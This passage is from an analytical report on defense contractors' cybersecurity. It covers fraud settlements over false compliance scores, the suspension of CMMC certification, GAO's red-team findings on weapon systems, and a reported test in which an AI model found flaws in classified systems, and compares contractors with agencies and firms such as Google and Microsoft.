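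| MORSECORP, 2025 | Reported 104 when its score was −142, and was slow to correct it | $4.6 million | Its head of security |
| Raytheon and Nightwing, 2025 | Used a development system without required controls or a security plan on 29 contracts and subcontracts | $8.4 million | A former Raytheon director of engineering |
| Aero Turbine and its owner, Gallant Capital Partners, 2025 | Lacked required controls and gave files to an unauthorised software firm in Egypt | $1.75 million | The companies themselves |
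| Georgia Tech Research Corporation, 2025 | Ran a laboratory without antivirus software and reported 98 for a network that prosecutors called fictitious | $875,000 | Two former members of the university's cybersecurity team |
| LOGZONE, 2026 | Billed the Navy while lacking important controls | $507,144 | Government assessors |
| Honeywell Aerospace, 2026 | Failed to meet the security requirements of a Pentagon contract | $2.04 million | A whistleblower |
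| ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, 2026 | Failed to meet the security requirements of Army, Missile Defense Agency and NASA contracts | $13 million | A whistleblower |

### What the settlements reveal

LOGZONE, a logistics company in Alabama, had the widest known gap between the score a contractor reported and the score assessors gave it. It gave itself a perfect 110 in October 2021, and government assessors gave it −170 in February 2024, according to Crowell & Moring's *Logged Out* (2026). LOGZONE agreed to pay about three-quarters of the roughly $682,000 it had received under two Navy contracts. The Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* noted that the claims were only allegations. But the −170 came from the assessors rather than from a lawyer's complaint, so it is fairly strong evidence about the company's network.

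The Raytheon case is the most directly relevant to software because it involved an internal system that staff used for unclassified development work between 2015 and 2021. Nightwing bought the business involved in 2024, after the alleged failures had ended, and shared in the settlement. Raytheon was large enough to afford a security plan. The government did not report that anyone had stolen code from the system.

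Georgia Tech had a better defence than most. The university said that the laboratory's research was open and involved no confidential information, and that nobody had breached its systems or leaked data. If so, the missing antivirus software put few government secrets at risk. The score of 98 would still have been misleading if, as prosecutors said, it did not describe any system the laboratory used for the contract work.

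The two most recent settlements differed widely in size. Honeywell Aerospace paid $2,042,518 over a single contract, according to the Justice Department's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M* (2026). That is a trivial amount for a company of its size. The case began with a whistleblower, Smoak (2026) reported in *Honeywell Aerospace to Pay Over $2M*. ILC Dover, best known for spacesuits, and ILC Astrospace settled for about $13 million over contracts with three agencies, according to Smoak's *ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace to Pay Record $13M* (2026). Their parent company said that it had resolved the issues before settling and admitted no liability, Starks (2026) reported in *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government*. In *ILC Dover Agrees to Pay Record High $13 Million* (2026), the whistleblower's lawyers at Whistleblower Law Collaborative called the sum a record.

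None of the eight settlements was based on a proven theft. Aero Turbine allegedly gave files to people who had no right to them, which is not a hack. The Aerojet whistleblower also accused the company of not fully disclosing earlier breaches, and the settlement did not resolve that dispute. The cases are therefore much better evidence of whether contractors reported honestly than of how much software rivals obtained.

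Whistleblowers started six of the eight cases, including at least three brought by people who had worked in security. The law is therefore a useful check on companies large enough to have a security team that disagrees with management, but a much weaker one on a small supplier whose only IT employee also fills in the self-assessment score.

The cases also take years. The Aerojet whistleblower sued in 2015 and the company settled in 2022, while the Raytheon settlement came four years after the alleged conduct ended. The eight settlements total about $40 million, a fifth of what RTX alone agreed to pay over its export violations. They are probably useful mainly as a deterrent, since a company can't know which employees might sue.

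Eight cases among tens of thousands of contractors can't show how common false scores are. Whistleblowers and prosecutors choose cases with large gaps and written warnings, so the typical error is probably much smaller than 246 or 280 points. The government has independently checked only some of the scores, so the number of undiscovered cases is unknown.

### Surveys of contractors' confidence

In CyberSheath's surveys, contractors have become less sure that their scores are accurate. The share who were extremely or very confident fell from 94% in 2024 to 89% in 2025 and 65% in 2026, even as the average score rose. The polling firm Merrill Research conducted the latest survey in May 2026, according to *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026). That was before the Pentagon suspended outside certification, so the suspension can't explain the fall.

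Some of the lost confidence may be a good sign, reflecting closer scrutiny or greater caution rather than less accurate scores. Each requirement has several detailed objectives, and a company preparing for an outside assessor has to produce evidence for all of them. Many contractors may have discovered in the process that they had been reading the requirements too generously. The MORSECORP settlement could also have made managers more cautious about vouching for a score.

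Only 63% of the survey's respondents said they had adopted multifactor login, more than eight years after the deadline, and only 1% considered themselves completely ready for certification. Among companies that had undergone an outside review, 63% passed on the first attempt. Those companies had chosen to go early and were probably better prepared than the rest, so the first-time failure rate across the industry could well be higher than 37%.

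A second survey, Kiteworks' *State of CMMC 2.0 Preparedness in the DIB* (2026), found a very different level of confidence, with 96% of 273 respondents saying they were confident that their score would survive a review. Only 60% of those confident respondents had a current score in the Pentagon's database. The rest presumably had scores that had expired or that they had never submitted.

The two surveys are hard to compare. Kiteworks surveyed people in late July, after the suspension, and its 96% may include people who were only somewhat confident. Its sample was also unusual, since 64% of respondents said they needed Level 3, which the Pentagon intended for a small minority of contractors, and 38% were in Europe. CyberSheath's sample seems more typical of the defense industry, so its 65% is probably the better guide.

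Both sponsors have a commercial interest in the findings. CyberSheath earns money from contractors who doubt their own compliance, and Kiteworks sells a platform for exchanging sensitive data. Kiteworks also counted using a federally authorised platform of that kind as one measure of a company's readiness. These interests are a reason to put more weight on the raw answers than on the indices and warnings built around them, though neither interest makes the answers false.

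### The suspension of outside certification

CMMC's second phase, due on 10 November 2026, was supposed to make these doubts matter less. On 13 July, the Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) announced the immediate suspension of that phase. Self-assessments and the contract clause requiring companies to protect CUI stayed in force, and the Pentagon said it would continue "select government-led assessments".

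According to Byte Back (2026), a memo accompanying the suspension told contracting officers to remove private certification from new solicitations, and from existing contracts at the next option period or administrative change. The instruction also covered the government's own Level 3 assessments.

#### The case for suspending it

The Pentagon's main argument was cost: it said that CMMC was forcing innovative companies out of defense work, and cited reports from the Small Business Administration. SC Media put the estimated cost to small businesses at more than $7 billion. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had earlier estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type. In Kiteworks' survey, 52% of respondents said they had withdrawn from a bid in the past year rather than seek certification, but the unusual sample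 makes that figure unreliable.

There were also too few assessors. About 80,000 companies would have needed the certification (Poireault, 2026, *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors*). In May 2026 only 103 firms could provide it (Host, 2026, *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*). Assessing every company once every three years would take almost 27,000 assessments a year, or about five a week for each assessment firm. An industry executive told Host that roughly 1% of the companies needing certification had it. If the Pentagon had kept to its schedule, it might have had to choose between waiving the rule and shutting out most of its suppliers.

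GAO had partly anticipated this. In March 2026 it reported that the Pentagon had not documented how it would handle a shortage of assessors, and warned that frequent waivers could undermine the programme's purpose. The Pentagon's inspector general had also found in 2025 that officials were not properly controlling how they authorised the assessment firms. It was reasonable to want more time to fix these problems.

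#### The case against suspending it

The cost argument against CMMC combines the expense of meeting the 110 requirements with the expense of proving compliance. The requirements were already compulsory, so CMMC mainly added the expense of proof. A company that CMMC drives out because it can't afford multifactor login was already breaking its contract. The strongest complaint is therefore about assessment fees and paperwork, and the Pentagon could have subsidised those for small firms or given them more time.

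The evidence on affordability is also mixed. CyberSheath's respondents spent an average of $155,204 a year on compliance, but 53% called their budget about right and another 24% said it was more than enough. Nine in ten favoured mandatory minimum standards. Cybersecurity Dive put the respondents' annual revenue at $500,000 to $1 million, which would make the average budget at least 15% of revenue. That is hard to reconcile with most respondents' satisfaction with their budgets, so the revenue range may be an error.

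Contractors' self-assessments have a poor record. *CMMC* (Alspach, 2026) quotes Eric Rockwell, who runs an assessment firm, as saying that "everybody was falsely reporting a perfect score" before the CMMC program. Rockwell has invested heavily in the certification business, and the negative average scores in CyberSheath's early surveys show that he was exaggerating. But LOGZONE did report a perfect score, and the problem came to light only through a government visit. Fraud lawsuits can't replace such visits, because they punish only companies that knew or recklessly ignored the truth. A company that sincerely misreads the requirements is just as vulnerable to theft, and only an assessor is likely to correct its mistake.

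Companies that had already paid for certification had a separate complaint. DefenseScoop reported that contractors were rushing to get assessed when the announcement came. Officials answered that "every dollar spent on security is a wise dollar spent". That is true of money spent on better controls, but less obviously so of the assessor's fee, which pays for a certification that competitors no longer need.

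On balance, the shortage of assessors justified delaying the general requirement but not removing Level 3, which relied on government staff and would have applied to far fewer companies. Those companies hold the data foreign intelligence services would most want, so checking them first would have been a sensible use of scarce assessors.

#### The review

The Pentagon set up a task force and gave it 60 days to recommend changes. Its request for comments already favoured one outcome, stating that the task force would use the answers to "definitively reduce compliance and cost burdens" on smaller companies, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy (2026). The request also asked how to do this without weakening the protection of federal data.

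SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports more than 1,100 responses, totaling over 10,000 pages. More than half supported the pause, which is unsurprising because the companies responding would have had to pay, but a sizeable minority did not endorse it.

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said in September that the programme should be more dynamic and depend less on assessments at a single point in time. There is a good argument for this, since software flaws appear every week and a three-yearly certificate can go out of date soon after the assessor leaves. Continuous monitoring would catch more of these flaws, provided that the government or an independent firm could see the results. If contractors only reported on themselves more often, the Pentagon would have more recent figures, but nobody outside the companies would have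 checked them.

Rockwell suggested lighter requirements for small companies that keep no CUI in digital form, with prime contractors taking more responsibility for what they share. This could spare many suppliers an expensive assessment. It would be little help to a machine shop that needs digital drawings to make an aircraft part, or to any company that writes software.

Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported on 27 October, two weeks before Phase 2 would have begun, that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps to address the programme's long-standing problems.

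## Attack tests on military software

An attack test tries out a company's security controls, whereas a self-assessment score or an audit counts the controls in place. Testers, often called a red team, attack a system with the owner's permission under agreed conditions and record how far they get and whether anyone notices. Like an audit, an attack test produces a result whether or not anyone has caught a spy.

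Most of the public results, though, concern weapons and military networks rather than the companies that build them. Taking over a weapon is different from stealing its source code. A weapon in service normally carries compiled software, which machines can run but people struggle to read. The source code stays on the builder's network, which has different defences and is monitored by different people. A company could therefore build a weapon with very weak passwords and still guard its own files well, or the reverse.

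Attack tests on weapons are still relevant to theft because they show whether a builder and its government customer catch basic mistakes and fix known flaws. Those habits probably carry over somewhat to the builder's own network, but the testers did not measure this.

### GAO's review of weapon systems, 2018

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), which the Senate Armed Services Committee requested, is the fullest public account of such tests. The Pentagon was then planning to spend about $1.66 trillion on its major weapons. GAO read test reports from 2012 to 2017 on selected weapons, including at least one from each service, and interviewed nine programme offices, the teams that manage a weapon's development. It named none of the weapons because their vulnerabilities are classified.

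Nearly every major programme that went through operational testing in those years had vulnerabilities serious enough to threaten its mission. One two-person test team got into a weapon system in an hour and had full control within a day. Another team could watch operators' screens and interfere with their work as they did it. A third used a pop-up message to tell users to insert two quarters to continue. Several teams could copy, change or delete data, and one downloaded 100 gigabytes, five times the amount stolen from QinetiQ in 2009.

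The testers mostly used simple tools. Poor passwords were a common problem, and one team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A Pentagon test official told GAO that such timings are a poor measure of security, since a determined attacker can spend months on a target and won't care whether a password takes hours or days to guess. The same objection applies to the one-hour break-in. The testers' speed is less informative than the little skill they needed, which means many other attackers could have done the same.

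Some weapons did better. One kept out remote attackers but not insiders or people who could get near it, such as a visitor touring a ship. Trenchant's isolated network had a similar weakness.

Operators were bad at noticing the attacks. One team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed even though it deliberately tried to be conspicuous. One weapon's intrusion alarm detected the testers, but it was always red, so the operators had learned to ignore it. When a team rebooted a system to imitate an attack, the operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal. In several tests, the system's logs had recorded the intrusion, but nobody had read them.

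The finding most relevant to contractors is that one programme had fixed only 1 of the 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment, and testers used the same vulnerabilities to take control again. Programme officials said that they had found a solution but that it had not been implemented because of contractor error. GAO did not give the contractor's side. Slow repairs are sometimes reasonable in weapons, where a faulty update could be catastrophic. Officials on one programme were supposed to install updates within 21 days of release, but fully testing one could take months.

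#### How programme officials answered

Many of the officials GAO met believed their weapons were secure, including some whose weapons had never had a cybersecurity test. When GAO asked one agency for evidence, its officials had no test results and instead listed the controls they had installed.

The test reports show why it is a mistake to judge security by checking that controls exist. One system limited each user's access according to their job, and an assessor with a checklist would have marked that control as in place. But a weakness elsewhere in the design exposed administrators' passwords to ordinary users, so the limits gave little protection. Some officials told GAO that attack tests are a better guide to security than compliance paperwork, which the Pentagon's scoring method for contractors relies on.

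Other officials had been through the tests but disputed the results, complaining that the testers had received more information and access than a real attacker would have. Test organisations and the NSA replied that the extra help makes up for limits on time and money that real attackers don't face. The theft cases support this reply. Hackers had already reached many weapons' designs, so a tester who has seen the design is a fairly realistic stand-in for a foreign intelligence service.

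#### What the tests left out

Most assessments lasted a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. The testers generally imitated attackers of low to moderate skill and looked for the easiest way in rather than every way in. GAO concluded that the Pentagon knew of only a fraction of its weapons' vulnerabilities.

There are also reasons not to read the results too harshly. The weapons were still in development, so their builders may have fixed some flaws before deployment. The results also mostly reflect policies from before 2014, when the Pentagon began to take cybersecurity more seriously. Until around then, programme offices tried to avoid cybersecurity tests, arguing that they had no cybersecurity requirements to meet.

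The most important omission for software theft is the contractor's own network. At least one system ran partly on its contractor's corporate network, which the testers were not allowed to attack. GAO did not look closely at the security of contractors' facilities either. CMMC Level 3's yearly penetration tests would have partly filled this gap if the Pentagon had not dropped Level 3 assessments from new solicitations.

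### The Pentagon's test office since 2018

The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the testing of major weapons and reports to Congress every year. The findings in its report on fiscal 2017 matched GAO's, as expected, because GAO drew on that report. DOT&E found that some network defences had improved but problems with installing software fixes and new defences persisted, according to Defense Daily's *DOT&E Report*.

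In 2024 the office was still recommending more attack-resistance tests, this time for every project in the Pentagon's programme to modernise its office computing and networks, according to Edwards (2024), in *DOD’s Annual Weapon Test Report Details Findings on Digital Modernization Efforts*. Many of those projects had no test strategy. They are computing projects rather than weapons, so these findings don't show whether weapons had improved since GAO's review.

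The office has since lost much of its capacity. GAO reported in June 2026 that staff cuts since May 2025 "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight" the office can provide, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that the office oversaw 237 to 266 programmes a year from fiscal 2021 to 2024, and that the number then fell sharply in a single year. Legis1 put the current list at 173, which is 27% below the lowest figure in those four years.

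Some programmes left the list for reasons such as finishing their tests, merging or being cancelled, and others because the office decided it no longer needed to oversee them. The remaining staff told GAO that they were now responsible for more weapons, often outside their own fields. GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented problems, though it did not identify a case where this had happened.

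DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) sets out plans to use data from a weapon's whole life, including the contractor's own tests, and to greatly reduce the separation between contractor and government testing. The rationale is sound, because engineers can fix a vulnerability far more cheaply early in development, and GAO had made a similar point about the cost of adding security late. But with fewer staff, the office may come to rely on the contractor's results instead of checking them, as the Pentagon did with self-assessment scores. Early testing by the contractor would be a clear gain if independent testers still attacked the finished system.

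### The Army's prototype command network

GAO's tests covered weapons mostly designed before the Pentagon worried about hackers. Anduril, which makes drones and military software, and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, are newer kinds of contractor that compete largely on the quality of their code. The closest public evidence on whether they also secure it better is an internal Army memo about Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). NGC2 is a battlefield network that the two companies and several others are building to bring the Army's data and applications together.

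Gabriele Chiulli, a senior technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, signed the memo on 5 September 2025. Reuters' *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025) made it widely known four weeks later. Chiulli wrote that the Army should treat the system as very high risk because of the likelihood that an adversary would gain "persistent undetectable access". According to ExecutiveGov, Chiulli also complained that the Army lacked the visibility and control it needed, and described a "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight".

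Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*, a digest of the press coverage, lists three specific failings:

- Any authorised user could see all the data.
- The system kept no log of what users did.
- Several applications from other companies had high-severity vulnerabilities.

The memo was a risk assessment, not an attack test, so it does not show that an intruder could have done what Chiulli feared. But the first two failings are worrying even without a break-in. Edward Snowden and Trenchant's general manager could take so much because they had unusually privileged accounts, whereas an ordinary user of this prototype could have read everything and left no record.

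Both companies rejected the criticism. Reuters reported that Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and that Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Palantir's statement could be true without contradicting the memo, which was about the whole network and the applications running on it. Poor control over who sees what can result from how the parts are combined, even if each part is secure.

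The Army said it had mitigated several of the risks, Pomerleau reports in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. The Army's chief information officer, Leo Garciga, said most of the problems had taken days or weeks to resolve and one application still needed work. If so, the repairs were much faster than in the weapon programme that fixed 1 of 20 flaws. The system was also a prototype, and an early assessment is supposed to find problems while they are cheap to fix. However, the evidence for the repairs is the word of the Army and the companies, all of whom wanted the project to continue.

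Anduril kept the work after the memo. In March 2026 the Army awarded the company a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion, and in June it chose Anduril's Lattice software to connect the network's data, applications and AI models, with Palantir as a partner, according to DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril lead NGC2 common data layer baseline* (2026).

By August the Army was describing a stricter process. Every application goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters the network, and security teams keep scanning it afterwards, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Army Cyber Command had also spent a year assessing the network's defences during field tests and passing its findings to the developers. These checks would address the vulnerable applications directly, but code scans would do less about users who can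 see too much, because that access depends on how the Army sets up the whole network.

### An AI model and the classified systems

On 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia said that Mythos, an AI model made by Anthropic, "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command.

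Warner made the remark in passing at a hearing on AI and the economy. The Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) lists four witnesses, from a technology industry group, two think tanks and the AI Now Institute. None represented the NSA. The NSA and Anthropic later declined to comment.

An anonymous US official gave a more limited account twelve days later in the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The official said that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had tested the model together, and that it had found certain vulnerabilities within hours but could not necessarily exploit them in that time. If this is right, the exercise was closer to a very fast vulnerability scan than to the tests GAO reviewed, in which people took control of systems.

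The official's version is more believable than Warner's because it is more precise and describes a smaller feat. But both are second-hand, and neither gives the number of systems, the seriousness of the flaws or the access the testers started with. The journalist Shashank Joshi, who had quoted Warner's remark in print, later wrote that taking it literally would be a mistake. SAN's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* quotes him as saying that the result surely depended on other tools and "very particular conditions".

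Security specialists had other reasons to think the threat was overstated. Jake Williams said in IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026) that classified networks give an attacker very little to target, because "you first have to get on the network to exploit anything". This is a good argument about foreign hackers, and it fits contractors' past losses, which came mostly from unclassified networks. It is less reassuring about insiders, especially where contractors have treated isolation as a reason not to scan their classified machines for flaws. Leaving those machines unscanned becomes more dangerous as tools for finding flaws improve.

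Adrian Sanabria, also speaking to IANS, said all the evidence so far indicated that Mythos needed an expert to direct it to find significant problems. That would hold back amateurs and many criminals, but foreign intelligence services already employ such experts. He was also judging only one model, in June 2026, and later models may need less help.

More than 100 security experts and executives made a different criticism that month in a letter to the government objecting to an order that restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models. They called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and many said they regularly used other models, including open-source ones, for security audits. This makes Mythos less remarkable but the general problem worse, because restricting one company's model would not keep similar abilities from rivals.

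Aaron Turner, another IANS specialist, advised organisations with classified networks to use extreme isolation for any system they cannot update as fast as AI may produce attacks. By GAO's account, many weapons would fall into that category, because updates take a long time to test and some weapons must return to particular locations to receive them.

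## Gaps in the public record and comparisons with other organisations

The public mostly hears about a contractor's security when something has gone wrong and somebody has a reason to disclose it. The public record therefore probably understates the number of thefts, because many stay hidden, and makes the typical contractor look worse than it is, because nobody writes about a company with nothing to report.

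### Biases in the record

Nobody can count the thefts that contractors never notice, and contractors often know little about the incidents they do report. GAO's *DOD Cybersecurity* (2022) examined a representative sample of the more than 1,500 incident reports that contractors were required to file between 2015 and 2021. In about 55% of the reports, the contractor didn't know whether the attack had succeeded. Another 36% described a successful compromise, and 9% described a failed attempt.

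Applying the 36% rate to 1,500 reports gives about 540 successful compromises, or between 420 and 660 allowing for sampling error. That is far more than the handful of cases the public knows in any detail, and the estimate excludes reports with unknown outcomes. The figures are also somewhat inconsistent, because companies reported an effect on protected defense information in 57% of cases but called only 36% successful. Some companies were probably guessing or read the form differently.

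Contractors also decide whether to report their own incidents. Under the Pentagon's final rule in the Federal Register (2016), a report is not by itself evidence of inadequate security, but contracting officers can still consider the incident when they judge a company's overall compliance. A legal commentary on JD Supra warns that this could lead to a poor performance rating or a False Claims Act suit. A company that has inflated its self-assessment score therefore has the most to lose by reporting. Still, contractors sent in 4,371 voluntary reports in the same period, almost three for every compulsory one, so many are willing to share information.

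Researchers and journalists also can't read the incident reports, because the Pentagon's Cyber Crime Center keeps them on a network for secret information. Some other Pentagon organisations monitor contractors' connections to military networks, but they did not pass the incidents they found to the center or to DCSA. Officials at the center told GAO that they hadn't known these reports existed.

Other biases make contractors look worse. Prosecutors, whistleblowers and journalists pick serious cases, and a successful defence usually leaves no public trace. Lockheed Martin described an attack it stopped in 2011, but a contractor normally gains little from publicising a successful defence and may help the next attacker. Inspectors, however, had little ability to target weak companies, apart from one follow-up visit, because the Pentagon did not know which contractors held CUI, let alone which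 protected it poorly.

### What the incident count can show

From March 2015 through June 2018, 126 contractors reported incidents to the Cyber Crime Center. We can't calculate a rate from this count because nobody knew how many contractors held CUI at the time. The best official figure is the Pentagon's estimate, in the 2016 rule, that 12,000 small businesses with prime contracts would handle protected defense information. The Pentagon had no database to check it against and said the estimate was "not made with a high level of certainty".

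126 ÷ 12,000 = 1.05%

The 126 contractors that reported an incident in 40 months equal about 1% of the 12,000 small prime contractors. This is not a breach rate, because the 126 include companies that had lost a laptop or disclosed something by accident. The 126 also may not all belong to the 12,000, since they could be of any size and could include subcontractors.

The result varies by a factor of about twenty between two estimates of how many companies held CUI. About 80,000 companies would have needed outside certification under CMMC, and dividing by that number gives a rate of 0.16%. The inspectors' 2019 sample suggests a smaller group, since only 8 of the 26 contractors they drew held CUI on their own networks. Applying that share to the 12,075 contractors with large contracts gives about 3,700 companies and a rate of 3.4%, though the sample was too small and informal to support a reliable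 estimate.

A low rate of reported incidents isn't evidence of safety either. The share of companies that report an incident depends on how many have one, how many of those notice it, and how many of those report it. A rate of 1% could mean that 2% of companies had an incident and half of them noticed and reported it, or that 20% had one and only one in twenty of those did. The public evidence isn't enough to tell which is true.

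### Thefts from contractors' classified networks

Known thefts by hackers from contractors' classified networks are rare. Good protection would produce that pattern, and so would secrecy.

Security failures in the classified tier are not rare. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) reports that DCSA documented 815 security violations by cleared contractors in fiscal 2025. A violation is a failure that could reasonably lead to the loss or compromise of classified information. Some were data spills, in which classified information ends up on an unclassified system. DCSA also recorded more than 1,000 unresolved vulnerabilities. The figures don't show how many violations led to theft.

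DCSA may also be missing problems. It oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities and carried out about 4,600 reviews that year. At that rate, it would review each facility every 2.7 years on average, but Pentagon guidance generally calls for a review every 12 or 18 months. According to GAO, DCSA conducts less than 40% of required inspections.

The best argument that contractors protect classified files well is that foreign hackers have spent years collecting contractors' unclassified files and piecing them together. They would have had less reason to do this if they could easily take the classified versions. Physical separation would plausibly explain why the classified files are hard to take. But intelligence services collect from many sources, so their interest in unclassified files doesn't prove that they failed to get classified ones.

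The lack of public cases adds little to that argument. If one in twenty thefts from these networks became public, there would be about an even chance of hearing of none even after thirteen thefts (0.95^13 ≈ 0.51). It is still reasonable to believe that separate networks make remote theft much harder, but the main reason to believe it is how they work. The argument hardly applies to insiders such as Peter Williams, who carried code off an isolated network by hand.

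### Government agencies

Contractors' security failures would be a stronger argument against using them if government agencies protected similar material better. The closest comparison is between two 2018 audits of missile defense data. One covered the seven contractors described earlier. The other, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Security Controls at DoD Facilities for Protecting Ballistic Missile Defense System*, covered government sites. The inspectors visited five of 104 locations, according to DatacenterDynamics, and did not choose them as a statistical sample.

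Inspectors found much the same problems at the Defense Department as at the contractors. Managers did not consistently require multifactor login or fix known flaws, according to Defense Daily's *IG Says DoD Not Properly Protecting Technical Missile Defense Info*. Some left server racks unlocked. Nextgov's *Poor Security Could Leave U.S. Defenseless Against Missile Attacks* (2018) reported that inspectors also warned that staff could copy secret data to removable media without encrypting it and without anyone monitoring how much they took.

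According to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Ballistic Missiles Have Poor Security Controls*, the government sites kept missile defense data only on classified networks. Contractors also kept some on unclassified networks. This gave the government sites an important advantage, because a missing control endangers data less on a separate network than on an office network. The samples are too small, and the censored version of the government audit gives too little detail, to show which group managed its networks better.

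Intelligence agencies have suffered some of the worst known losses of hacking tools. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing tools from the NSA, including EternalBlue. The leak shows that even one of the world's most capable cyber agencies could lose its own tools. The US government has never publicly explained how the group got them. The loss could have involved an employee, a contractor or a hacked server, so it is weak evidence about any particular way of running an organisation.

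The CIA's loss is better documented. In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing the agency's hacking tools under the name Vault 7. An internal CIA task force concluded that an employee had stolen at least 180 gigabytes of data in the spring of 2016, and perhaps as much as 34 terabytes. Senator Ron Wyden released part of the task force's report in 2020. In 2022 a jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA software engineer, of the theft, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison for that and other crimes.

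The task force found failings at the CIA like those an audit might find at a careless contractor: staff shared administrators' passwords, the agency had no effective controls on removable media, and users could access old data indefinitely. The CIA learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks announced it, about a year later. The task force wrote that if a rival state had stolen the tools and not published them, the agency might still not have known. A contractor could also be unaware of a theft, which is another reason not to treat the absence of public cases as strong evidence of good security.

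The Pentagon also has trouble reporting its own incidents, which makes contractors' incomplete reports look less exceptional. GAO examined 30 intrusions and similar attacks on Pentagon networks that might have involved an enemy, and found that officials had not written the required report to commanders for 29 of them. Hackers also breached the Defense Information Systems Agency's network in 2019 and may have obtained people's Social Security numbers.

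### Commercial firms

Commercial technology companies offer a rough idea of what happens without Pentagon supervision. In January 2010 Google announced that hackers in China had stolen some of its intellectual property in an attack it detected in December 2009. The New York Times later reported that the hackers had taken source code for the system that controlled users' passwords. The same campaign hit at least twenty other companies, reportedly including the defense contractor Northrop Grumman. Too little is publicly known about each company's losses to compare them.

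The Russian intrusion into Microsoft began in late November 2023, when hackers guessed the password of an old test account that lacked multifactor login. Microsoft detected them on 12 January 2024 and announced the breach a week later. At first it reported only that the hackers had read the emails of senior managers and other staff. In March it added that they had used information from those emails to reach some of its source code. Microsoft had a very large security team but still missed a basic control, and the attack continued after it detected the hackers.

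Microsoft has some government supervision because it sells cloud services to the Pentagon under security rules. But the hackers entered through the corporate systems it ran for its own business.

Linwei Ding's theft from Google is closer to the contractor insider cases. Ding, a software engineer, uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The files covered Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. During this period he became involved with one Chinese technology company and founded another. Prosecutors said he avoided detection by pasting text into a note-taking app and converting the notes to PDFs. Google noticed in December 2023, when he uploaded more files from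 China.

Ding's lawyers said that more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The lawyers had a motive to emphasise this number, because they were arguing that the documents were not trade secrets. If the number is right, Google relied heavily on its employees' honesty, as Los Alamos did with Wen Ho Lee.

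In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). The trade secret convictions stood. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reported a sentence of one year minus a day and restitution of nearly $190,000.

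Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The Wire China reported that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the secrets to anyone. The case shows that an employee could copy valuable AI files for a year, but not that a rival government obtained them.

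Google had lost files to an insider before. Anthony Levandowski, who had worked on its self-driving cars, pleaded guilty to one of 33 counts of trade secret theft and was sentenced to 18 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

The cases with reasonably clear dates allow a rough comparison of how quickly organisations noticed a theft or intrusion.

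| Organisation and start of the theft or intrusion | Type | Time until it noticed | How it found out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NSA (Harold Martin), 1990s | Government agency | About two decades | Apparently a tip from outside |
| CIA (Vault 7), 2016 | Government agency | About a year | WikiLeaks announced the leak |
| Trenchant (Peter Williams), 2022 | Contractor | 30 months | The FBI told it |
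| Google (Linwei Ding), 2022 | Commercial firm | About 18 months | It detected a later upload |
| Microsoft, 2023 | Commercial firm | Six or seven weeks | Its own security team |

Both commercial firms found the problem themselves, while the contractor and the agencies needed help. QinetiQ, similarly, repeatedly learned of intrusions from outsiders. However, five cases can't establish a pattern, and Microsoft's involved hackers while the others involved insiders. Google and Microsoft also have some of the best-funded security teams. A small commercial software company would probably do no better than a small defense supplier.

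### Whether supervision itself helps

No public study appears to isolate the effect of government supervision on theft. A simple comparison of supervised and unsupervised companies would make supervision look less effective than it is, because governments supervise companies that hold secrets, which also makes those companies targets for spies. Supervised companies also have to report incidents that others can keep private.

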